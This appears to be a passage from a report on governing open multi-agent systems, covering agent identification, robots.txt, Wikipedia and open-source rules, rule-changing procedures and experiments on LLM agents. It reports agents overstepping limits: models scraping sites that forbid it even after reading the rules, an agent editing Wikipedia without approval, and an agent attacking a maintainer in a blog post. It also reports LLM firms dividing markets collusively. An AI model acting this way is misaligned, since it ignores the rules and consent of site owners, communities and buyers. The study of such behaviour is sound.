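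*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way to make such claims checkable. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The site fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their document is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) had set out the idea the year before, in May. Companies haven't waited for a final standard. Castle, a security company, has published code for checking the signatures on requests from OpenAI's agent.

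A valid signature proves that the sender held a key published at that address when it signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for what it is doing. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours.

An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Signatures therefore help with only half of the problem that Friedman and Resnick studied. They let an agent build a good reputation that impostors can't borrow, but an agent can still escape a bad reputation by changing its address.

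*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would include a unique identifier, a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any copies that created this one or that it created. If an agent starts ten others to make scam calls, an investigator could follow the links back to the original.

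A site can rely on such an ID only if nobody has altered it on the way, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues show how existing encryption and signature methods could establish the first three conditions. They leave for future work whether the author can be trusted and whether the information is accurate. They found, for example, that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its published description of the system.

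*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a link between an agent and a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only if the agent does harm. This is probably the most useful kind of identification for a designer worried about offenders who come back, since a legal identity is much harder to replace than a web address.

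| What the site receives | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A name sent with the request | Nothing | Whether the name is real |
| A signed request | The signer held a key published at a certain address | Who runs the agent and how it behaves |
| An ID with a description and incident record | What the ID's author says about this copy of the agent | Whether the author is honest and the record is complete |
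| A link to a legal identity | Who may have to answer for the agent | Whether that person or company has behaved well |

Certificates are meant to fill this gap by having somebody vouch for an agent's conduct, but they are only as reliable as the checks behind them. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified. A site's designer may therefore do better to record what each identified agent has done there.

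### robots.txt: a voluntary rule for crawlers

Since 1994, website owners have been able to set rules for other people's crawlers by publishing a text file called robots.txt. The file lists which crawlers may fetch which pages and how long they should wait between requests. It doesn't block anything, so it works only if the crawlers' operators choose to follow it.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of four versions of robots.txt on one busy university website, each used for two weeks. The baseline version imposed almost no restrictions. The others asked for a 30-second wait between requests, limited most crawlers to one section of the site, or barred most of them entirely. Eight crawlers, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the two stricter versions. The table shows roughly what share of the crawlers' activity complied.

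| Type of crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors of AI training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI assistants fetching pages for a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Search-ranking tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers run by a program, with no visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Overall, compliance fell as the rules became stricter, as one would expect of a norm with no punishment behind it. But the average gives more weight to busy crawlers, so a crawler that reads the file once and leaves contributes little to it, and Kim and colleagues left out any that made fewer than five visits. The figures therefore don't show that three-quarters of crawlers ignore a ban. The 62% probably overstates the rule's effect, because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to.

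Compliance varied greatly between companies. When told to stay out, the crawlers named GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot requested only robots.txt, which is always allowed. Only 3% of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider complied. Some violations may have come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. Signed requests would reveal these impostors.

Later figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to websites, reported in its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit also found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached pages that were off limits. The first figure is a share of requests and the second is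 a share of agents, so they don't show a trend.

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested agents more directly in *ScrapeBench*. They told six language models to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping, 602 of them in robots.txt and the rest only in their terms of service. Five of the models almost never complied with the prohibitions, and the sixth, Grok 4.2, complied 11% of the time. A comparison group of 180 people complied about as rarely.

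The models often broke the rules even after seeing them. When the instructions included links to the rules, Claude Opus 4.6 opened practically every robots.txt file but complied only 41.5% of the time. When the instructions included the full text and a warning about the law, it complied 85.9% of the time, but Qwen3 Max complied only 13.8% of the time. A website's owner can't add such a warning to the user's instructions. Fetching one home page is also a minor violation, and newer models may behave differently.

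### What websites did when crawlers ignored the rule

Many owners started by writing stricter rules. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal to let sites set terms for AI agents, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in several large web collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* reports that 12.7% of sites now ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% ban all bots. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check for these bans in sites' robots.txt files.

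Site owners then turned to blocking, which doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. TollBit counted a 336% increase in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots over the year to mid-2025. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and began testing a service that lets sites charge crawlers for each page (Crawlbase, 2026). Cloudflare also began accepting signed requests as proof of a crawler's identity that day.

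In effect, the web moved from a norm without sanctions to regimentation at the entrance. Site owners had never controlled how crawlers behaved, but they controlled whether their servers answered. This control is limited, because an agent working through a person's ordinary browser is hard to tell from the person. The law may not fill this gap. In August 2026, a US appeals court overturned a temporary ban that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that didn't announce itself, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026).

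### Wikipedia: approval before editing

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but the English edition requires approval for bots. The operator describes the task publicly, and a group of experienced volunteers reviews it, usually after a short trial. Approval covers only that task, so a bot approved to fix broken links would need separate approval to write biographies.

This process suits a program that does one predictable job. In early March 2026, an AI agent named TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles without applying. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its owner as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes itself.

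A volunteer noticed the new articles and asked the account about them, and it immediately admitted that it was an AI. ForkLog reports that another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it for being an unapproved bot. The agent complained about its treatment in a series of blog posts but conceded that it hadn't applied for approval and that the block was fair.

The approval rule gave editors a reason to block the agent without showing that its articles were bad. But they caught it partly because it was honest about being an AI, and an agent that denied this might have lasted longer. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes editors disagreeing about whether the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covers every AI agent, since an agent could edit as slowly and irregularly as a person.

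Later that month, editors adopted a broader rule about the text itself. Earlier guidance had only barred people from using AI to generate whole new articles. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that editors may now use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, but they must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content of its own. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that the vote was 40 to 2 and that TomWikiAssist wasn't the reason for the change.

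A community can admit agents only to tasks where people check the results. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales ruled out direct editing but suggested that agents could alert volunteers to news they might otherwise miss.

### Open-source projects: vetting the contributor

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. Volunteers called maintainers have to review each change, which can take much longer than generating it with an AI model. Several projects have therefore restricted such contributions:

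- Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI language tools in April 2024. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns.
- NetBSD, another operating system, decided a month later to presume that AI-generated code has copyright problems. Developers need written permission from its core team before adding any.
- The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and many of the others were AI-generated.
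- The developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a system called Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it can refuse contributions from anyone whom a trusted member hasn't vouched for.

A ban like Gentoo's depends on contributors admitting that they used AI, so it has the same weakness as Wikipedia's rules. Curl's change doesn't require anyone to detect AI, because it removes the reward for sending in dozens of doubtful reports, but people who find real flaws lose the reward too. Vouching makes a new name nearly useless until somebody with a reputation to lose supports it, but a capable newcomer who knows nobody may struggle to get in.

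Agents can also take opportunities away from people. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's change to a piece of code the project had set aside for human beginners to practise on. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Closing the proposal was quick and kept the change out of the code, but the project could not control what the agent did elsewhere.

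### Do gates keep out the wrong agents?

Any of these gates can exclude harmless agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to open 555 merchants' home pages with two programs that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites, or 18.9%, neither program could read the page. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Some of these businesses may not realise that they are turning away customers' agents, a mistake that default settings and blanket bans make easy.

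Such blocking also gives agents a reason to hide what they are. If a site refuses an agent that identifies itself but serves one that poses as a person, honest operators lose business to dishonest ones. A designer should therefore avoid treating agents worse for identifying themselves. A site could, for example, give identified agents higher limits than anonymous visitors.

Another worry is that whoever issues credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. Friedman and Resnick acknowledged that the issuer of once-only names would be a monopolist, because competing issuers would have to share lists of who already had one. They suggested auctioning the position to a company that agreed to a fixed fee and regular audits. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that if only large AI companies could provide IDs, people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to rely on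 one of those companies. They suggested a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

Signed requests don't need a central issuer, since anyone can publish a key. But the sites, or the companies that filter their traffic, still decide which signatures to accept. Cloudflare blocks crawlers, checks their signatures and runs a payment system for them, so an agent it doesn't recognise could lose access to a large part of the web at once.

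The best reply to these objections is that newcomers are at a disadvantage even when a community has no entry requirements. Friedman and Resnick proved that if anyone can take a new name for free, a community that wants to sustain cooperation has to treat newcomers with suspicion. A modest deposit or a free credential may be easier on an honest newcomer than distrust from everyone it meets.

This reply justifies having some gate, but not making everyone use the same one. A site could let an agent qualify with a deposit, a link to a legal identity, a sponsor or a good record under a signed address, so that no single issuer could shut it out. Agents with none of these could still enter with low limits, much as Moltbook allows new agents only three posts on their first day. In 2024, Chan and colleagues similarly recommended slower service, rather than an outright ban, for AI systems without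 an ID.

A low limit on each account doesn't stop an owner who opens a thousand accounts, since at three posts a day each, they can still make 3,000 posts a day. The site can also limit the total number of posts from all unproven accounts, but an attacker could then use up that allowance and leave honest newcomers waiting. To prevent this, the site could reserve part of the allowance for newcomers willing to do useful work first, such as checking other agents' posts.

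## Who should set the standards, and how can the agents take part in changing them?

In most of the methods so far, the designer decides what the agents ought to do, and the agents decide only whether to comply. A designer can instead fix the procedure for making rules and let the agents decide what the rules say. Agents often know things the designer doesn't. For example, an agent that keeps losing trades because of a clumsy ban on repeated posts will probably notice the problem before anyone who reads the log. Agents may also be more willing to follow a rule they helped to make, though a vote won't stop an agent that gains by cheating.

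### Hart's three rules about rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart proposed a separate rule to remedy each of the three defects he saw in a society without laws.

| Defect | Remedy | Example on the posting site |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: members can't settle what the norms are | A rule of recognition, which identifies the valid rules | A rule is valid only if it appears on the site's public rules page |
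| Stasis: norms change only as habits slowly drift | A rule of change, which gives someone the power to make and repeal rules | Members can amend the page by a two-thirds vote |
| Inefficiency: nobody has the authority to decide whether someone broke a norm | A rule of adjudication, which names the judges and their procedure | A panel of three members decides disputes |

A rule of recognition exists only if people use it, and on Hart's account, use by officials matters most. If the site's moderators delete posts according to a private list, that list is the real rulebook, even if the public page lists different rules.

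The designer can give these powers to members separately. For example, the designer might let members amend the rules but keep the power to appoint judges, or might write the rules and let members judge each other.

### Letting members change the rules, but only so far at a time

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a procedure for changing rules in enough detail for a computer to run it. In its example, several agents share one resource, such as a storage device, and a chair decides whose turn it is. While the system is running, any agent except the chair can propose a new rule, such as giving priority to a certain kind of task instead of serving agents in order of arrival. If another agent seconds the proposal and nobody objects, it takes effect at once. If someone objects, the two sides argue their case and the agents vote. Agents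 under a penalty for breaking the rules can't vote, and a designer could also exclude recent arrivals.

Agents can also vote to change the voting rule. Artikis mentions a case where changing the resource rules takes a two-thirds majority but changing the voting rule takes only a simple majority. A group with 55% of the votes could then lower the two-thirds threshold to a simple majority and change the resource rules however it liked. A designer who wants the two-thirds rule to protect minorities should make it at least as hard to change as the resource rules. The levels of rules have to stop somewhere, and Artikis leaves the rules at the top level fixed.

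The designer can also limit how much one proposal may change the rules. To do this, the designer assigns a whole number to each possible setting of a rule, so that a set of rules becomes a point on a grid, and then caps the distance between the current point and the proposed one.

Suppose members of the posting site can change two rules. The daily limit for newcomers can be 3, 10, 30 or 100 posts, or there can be no limit, and the designer numbers these settings 0 to 4. The penalty for an infringing image can be a warning, a suspension for a day, a week or a month, or closure of the account, also numbered 0 to 4. The current rules, 10 posts and a week's suspension, are the point (1, 2). The designer caps the straight-line distance at 1.5.

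| Proposal | Point | Distance | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 posts, suspension for a week | (2, 2) | 1 | Yes |
| 30 posts, suspension for a day | (2, 1) | 1.4 | Yes |
| 100 posts, suspension for a week | (3, 2) | 2 | No |
| No limit, warning only | (4, 0) | 3.6 | No |

Members can move to any of eight neighbouring points, out of 24 alternatives, and the designer doesn't need an opinion on which is best.

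The cap limits how fast the rules can change but not where they end up. Members could get from the current rules to unlimited posts and only warnings, (4, 0), in three permitted steps, through (2, 1) and (3, 0). The delay is still useful because everyone can see the effects of each step before taking the next. A designer who wants to rule out that outcome can add a second cap on the distance from the original rules. If that cap were 2.5, members could never get to (4, 0), but they could still choose 100 posts and a day's suspension.

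In Artikis's design, an agent that proposes too large a change breaks a rule and may face a penalty, but the change is still valid if the others adopt it. Agents have no power to propose some combinations of rules that contradict each other, so any attempt has no effect. The site's designer could treat the combination of unlimited posts and mere warnings the same way.

The designer has influence beyond setting the cap, because the designer also numbers the settings. If going from 10 posts to 30 counted as three steps instead of one, the cap would forbid that proposal too. Artikis also considers permitting a change only if the designer expects the system to work better afterwards, or at least well enough. He warns that badly chosen thresholds could make most sets of rules impossible for the agents to change, and he uses a reasoning program to check for this in advance. Such checks show which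 changes the procedure allows, but not how agents with competing goals would vote.

### Agreements between organisations that share instruments

Voting suits members who accept that they may lose. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh considers members such as laboratories, universities and individual scientists, none of which has authority over the others. His main case is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project planned to last 30 years. Its designers expected thousands of participants to share tens of thousands of buoys, underwater gliders and other instruments, most of which the project wouldn't own. People usually arranged this kind of sharing by phone, which would be too slow at that scale.

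In Singh's model, members join organisations, and an organisation can be a member of another. Each organisation defines roles with entry qualifications, privileges such as using a sensor, and liabilities such as returning it on request. Software blocks any unauthorised action inside the system. For actions outside it, such as altering a borrowed instrument or publishing the data on another website, the organisation relies on prohibitions and penalties.

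In one example, laboratories at Chesapeake Bay and Monterey Bay form a joint organisation to study salinity and algae. A Monterey researcher called Ryzard misuses an instrument that belongs to Bejan at Chesapeake. Bejan complains to his own laboratory, which passes the complaint through the joint organisation to Monterey. Chesapeake does not need any power over Ryzard, because Monterey has that power and risks expulsion from the joint organisation if it does not punish him.

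Both laboratories must consent to any change in the terms. Each decides in its own way, perhaps through a director or by polling its members. If they can't agree, the one that wants the change may leave, provided it follows the existing terms for leaving. Requiring everyone's consent protects both laboratories but would make changes difficult in a larger group. If 20 organisations each had an independent 95% chance of approving a reasonable change, all 20 would approve it only 36% of the time.

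Judges can also make exceptions. Singh imagines a researcher who breaks an agreement by telling the press about a dangerous algae bloom. The organisation finds a violation but excuses it because the warning protected the public.

Even here, the ocean observatory keeps some central power. It issues identities, sets the basic rules for all the smaller organisations and can cancel an account. Singh also assumes that the members are broadly cooperative, which is more plausible for oceanographers than for anonymous sellers. The threat of expulsion works because Monterey wants to keep the partnership. By working through scenarios like Bejan's complaint, Singh shows that the model can represent them, but he doesn't measure whether members would have fewer disputes than they had by phone.

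### Agents ask, and an "Oracle" approves

Many agents can tell that a rule is hurting them without being able to write a better one. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, therefore divide the work:

1. An agent asks for a change. It may have run into trouble while obeying the rules, found that breaking one repeatedly makes sense, or thought of something better.
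2. The request goes to a synthesiser, a program that the system assigned to the agent on arrival. The synthesiser can reject the request or draft a norm.
3. The synthesisers discuss the draft, possibly revise it, and decide together whether it should go ahead.
4. An "Oracle", which sees the state of the whole system, makes the final decision. In some systems a person has to approve it.
5. The synthesisers announce the new norm, and each agent decides whether to adopt it.

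For example, a buyer's agent on the posting site might complain that sellers keep changing their prices after a buyer accepts. Its synthesiser could draft a norm that sellers must keep to an accepted price for 24 hours. Another synthesiser that serves currency traders might object that 24 hours is far too long for them, and the two synthesisers could agree on an exception.

The Oracle has good reasons to refuse some drafts, since each synthesiser sees only part of the system, a new norm may conflict with outside rules, and constant changes could destabilise the system. But requiring its approval restores much of the central power. The designer also supplies the synthesisers, so the designer's programs decide which requests go ahead, how to word them and whether they pass. The agents affected can't vote at any stage. They can request a change at the beginning and refuse to comply at the end,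 which is closer to a right of petition than to self-government.

If the site makes most of its money from sellers, its Oracle might reject every norm that helps buyers, and the buyers would have no way to prove bias. The designer could reduce this risk by letting members choose the synthesisers, requiring the Oracle to give reasons, and restricting its veto to a published list of grounds. The designer could also let a large majority of members override a veto.

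Morris-Martin and colleagues considered letting agents read the synthesisers' discussion but worried that many wouldn't understand it. Agents that run on language models could understand it, so this is now a weaker reason to keep the discussion private. A more practical problem is that synthesisers handle one request at a time, so an owner with a thousand accounts could fill the queue with trivial requests. The site would need to limit requests per owner. The framework is a proposal that hasn't been tested in experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents would ask for norms that helped anyone else.

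### What can communities that govern themselves teach a designer?

Morris-Martin and colleagues took two ideas from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that people affected by rules should help make them, and that rules should fit local needs. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied shared resources such as fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures, where each user gains by taking more but the resource suffers if everyone does. She found communities that had prevented this without private ownership or state control, some for centuries, though many people thought one or the other was necessary. She identified eight principles that the lasting communities tended to share.

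| Principle | What it could mean on the posting site |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Everyone knows which accounts may post |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Currency traders and booksellers have different posting limits |
| A say for most of those affected by the rules | Members can propose and vote on changes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Members check posts, and others can review their decisions |
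| Penalties that grow with the offence | A warning comes before a suspension |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A small panel hears complaints within a day |
| Freedom to organise without outside interference | The site's owner doesn't overturn every vote |
| Smaller groups within larger ones | Each community makes its own rules within the site's |

The seventh principle is the easiest for a designer to break. Members have little reason to spend time on rules that the owner will discard.

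Ostrom compared real communities, and the principles describe what the successful ones had in common, so adopting them doesn't guarantee success. Those communities also had stable populations. A farmer who expects to share a canal with the same neighbours for 30 years has a strong reason to keep their trust. An agent on the posting site may have less reason to, because it may be gone the next day.

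Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Artikis translated Ostrom's ideas into logical rules that computers can execute. In an example from Pitt and Hart's *For Flux Sake*, a chair has the power to announce the result of a vote only if voting has closed, enough members took part and the winner follows from the agreed counting method. Members can change the quorum or the counting method without rewriting the rest of the program.

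This flexibility means that a system with ten rules, two settings per rule and five possible values per setting has 5²⁰ possible versions, or about 95 trillion. Pitt and Hart doubt that any one version is best for every population and environment, or that a planning program could work out the ideal one for a given case. Agents adapt to a new rule, and by then it may no longer suit them. Pitt and Hart also acknowledge that earlier research on these self-governing institutions mostly used populations of fixed size, whose abilities didn't change, in fairly static surroundings. Its results therefore can't establish how well Ostrom's principles work when agents come and go.

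Self-government takes resources too. Pitt and Hart point out that there is no use in calculating the fairest division of computing time if the calculation uses it all up. Farmers in Ostrom's irrigation systems monitored each other most effectively when one was finishing a turn at taking water and the next was starting, because both were at the canal anyway. The posting site might similarly have buyers check the posts they were already going to read.

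Communities can save effort by paying a few members extra to evaluate the rules for everyone. Pitt and Hart see this as a possible start of oligarchy, or rule by a small group. The evaluators may come to prefer rules that benefit them individually but serve the community badly, and report that the rules are working well. The other members won't notice, because they have stopped evaluating the rules themselves. Choosing evaluators at random and replacing them often would make this harder, though each new group would have to learn the job.

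### One ruler, a few platforms or separate institutions?

All of these schemes operate inside one system, but agents trade across many. Baronchelli borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who acts for someone else, and an author, who gives the actor that authority. If an owner authorises an agent to buy a bicycle, the purchase binds the owner. But when thousands of agents bargain with each other, standard prices and terms emerge that no owner authorised. Payment in advance could become standard across a market, for example, even though each seller authorised only its own agent to ask for it.

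Such terms can do harm without anyone breaking a rule. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The sellers in this market have made no agreement that an overcharged buyer could point to.

There are three main answers to the question of who should have authority over these terms.

Hobbes would have had a single sovereign set the standards. One authority could settle any dispute and would leave offenders nowhere to go, but its mistakes would affect everyone. It would also need powers over companies in many countries, and none of those countries has agreed to give up such powers.

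Baronchelli thinks a few large platforms are more likely to end up in charge, each tightly controlling its own agents but unable to settle disputes with the others. If an agent from one platform cheats a buyer from another, the buyer's platform can't punish the agent, and the agent's own platform has little reason to.

Baronchelli prefers a third arrangement, in which different institutions have different powers. In existing markets, a stock exchange sets the rules for trading, a regulator investigates abuse and courts decide disputes. He judges an arrangement by whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anybody with the authority to correct it. A market in which each platform judges complaints about itself would often fail by this standard.

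Several proposals describe parts of such an arrangement:

- Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, proposes layers of councils that would make rules and judge cases across many online platforms, so that ordinary people have some control over them. He had human users in mind, but a council could hear complaints about agents too.
- Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) summarises a proposal by Virgilio Almeida, Fernando Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça for polycentric governance, which means having several centres of authority instead of one. They think AI agents are hard to govern because they act like participants and institutions at the same time.
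- Singh's chain of complaints suggests how platforms could deal with each other. Each would have to discipline its own agents or lose access to the shared market.

Councils would still depend on whoever runs the computers. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern democratically. The technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes it does so slowly or not at all. One solution is to give the community's software administrative powers, so that successful votes take effect automatically. The team would then lose its informal veto, but also its chance to stop a vote that would accidentally delete everyone's posts. A short delay before each change would keep some of that protection.

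In economics, the dispute is over whether to design markets for agents or let them grow. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. They argue for building barriers first, because agents act too fast for people to intervene in time. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. One barrier they suggest is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The tokens that agents could earn by checking posts are a simple example, since they are worthless outside the site.

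A barrier strong enough to stop every crisis would also stop the agents from doing anything useful for people, so it has to let some things through. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single company or government can decide how much. If one platform limits how fast its agents may trade, owners in a hurry can take theirs elsewhere.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. Unless something changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Platforms that adopt a common rule therefore need a way to put pressure on those that don't, such as refusing to trade with them. This is still only an idea. Agreeing on one narrow rule, such as sharing records of proven fraud, would be a more realistic start than writing a constitution for the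 whole agent economy.

### Should agents vote, or only their owners?

Artikis gives votes to agents, which is risky when anyone can copy an agent. Suppose 100 owners have one agent each, and 60 of them oppose a rule that would let sellers demand payment in advance. One of the 40 owners who support it could start 21 copies of their agent, and the rule would pass by 61 votes to 60.

Excluding recent arrivals from voting would only make this owner start the copies earlier. Charging for accounts helps if votes aren't worth much. At 25 points per account, the copies would cost 525 points, but a large seller might gain thousands of points from the rule.

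Giving each owner one vote removes the advantage of copying agents, provided the site can check who the owners are. It also fits Singh's view of an agent as a stand-in for a person or organisation, since an agent that makes choices on its owner's behalf doesn't need a second vote to protect the same interests. The case for giving agents votes would be stronger if they had interests of their own, but none of these designs assumes that they do.

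Owners may not have time to vote on every posting limit, so many would probably let their agents vote for them. If 70 of the 100 owners used the same language model and left the decision to it, the company that trained the model could in effect decide the result, even though each owner had only one vote.

Some owners would also have better representatives than others. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees. People with a stronger model got better deals. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did, which suggests that owners might not notice if their agents were also worse at arguing for rules.

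A sensible compromise is to let agents request changes, draft rules and argue about them, while owners make the important decisions. Owners could leave routine votes to their agents under written instructions, but vote themselves on entry conditions, serious penalties and the voting system. The site could also publish the results by model to show whether all the agents running on one model had voted the same way.

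If each owner had one vote, a company whose 5,000 agents bring in half the site's trade would have the same say as someone with one agent that posts twice a year. The company might leave if hobbyists repeatedly outvoted it. Requiring two majorities for important changes, one of owners and one weighted by trade, would prevent either group from imposing rules on the other, but it would also make bad rules harder to repeal.

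Some of the people affected by a site's rules don't own any agent on it. Photographers lose income when agents publish their pictures without permission, and most owners might vote to allow it. A site could give such people seats on the panel that judges complaints, or let them propose rules. But the law would still hold the site responsible for infringing images, so the designer has to prevent members from changing the ban on them.

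## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

Most of the theory behind these methods assumes agents that pursue payoffs, either by calculating them or by learning from experience. An agent that runs on a language model can also read a norm in plain language, so the designer can state it directly. Such an agent already has habits from its training, which may support the norm or undermine it. Many agents with different owners may run on the same model, in which case they can all make the same mistake at once.

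*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) shows how alike these agents can be. In a game about extracting resources, 92% of the agents running on Claude, 95% of those on Nova and all of those on Llama followed the same cooperative pattern. People vary much more and include free riders, although the human results came from a different game.

### Do language models respond to payoffs?

A payment or a fine is useful only if it changes what agents do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested how five models respond to payoffs in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

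A player that pays a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, the money is not at risk, and a player that contributes just loses what it pays.

Four of the five models contributed even when *p* was zero. The table shows the average contribution per player in that case, in groups of six copies of one model. The original prompt described a "climate account" and a "disaster". The neutral version removed this language, and the last version added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

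| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

This is a problem for promised payments, because Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, and contributing at zero risk is a dominated action. One sentence about the goal mostly fixed the problem for three models but did almost nothing for Grok. In an open system, each agent's owner writes that sentence, so the designer may not know whether an agent will respond to a payment until they offer one.

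Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk. It contributed 7.7 units when *p* was 10% and 20.1 when *p* was 90%, while Claude contributed about 20 at both levels. Claude's steady contribution isn't necessarily an error, since a very cautious player might do the same. But if agents are similarly insensitive to the chance of a fine, doubling the chance of catching violations may not improve compliance.

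Asking the agents wouldn't have revealed this. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified which strategy paid more on average, but they contributed about the same amount regardless. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, so the strongest models may behave differently.

### A rule with and without penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make two products. One firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs.

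The firms can compete in both products, or each can keep to its cheaper one and leave the other to its rival. Dividing the market like this gives each firm something close to a monopoly. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues found that language models do this without talking to each other or being told to collude.

Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what competing firms would produce in equilibrium. They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than in that equilibrium. A run got the top grade if, for example, a firm was more than 2.5 times as specialised as it would be in equilibrium.

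They tested three conditions:

- **No governance.** The firms' instructions told them only to maximise long-run profit.
- **A written rule.** Each firm's prompt also contained a "constitution" that banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that someone might monitor their decisions.
- **An enforced rule.** A public file, called a governance graph, listed the statuses a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what would move it from one to another, and how it could return to good standing.

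In the third condition, one program compared output and market shares with fixed thresholds, and another applied the steps in the file. Fines began at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by diversifying again. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's. The programs never changed a firm's production plan, except that a suspended firm couldn't produce anything.

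| | No governance | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
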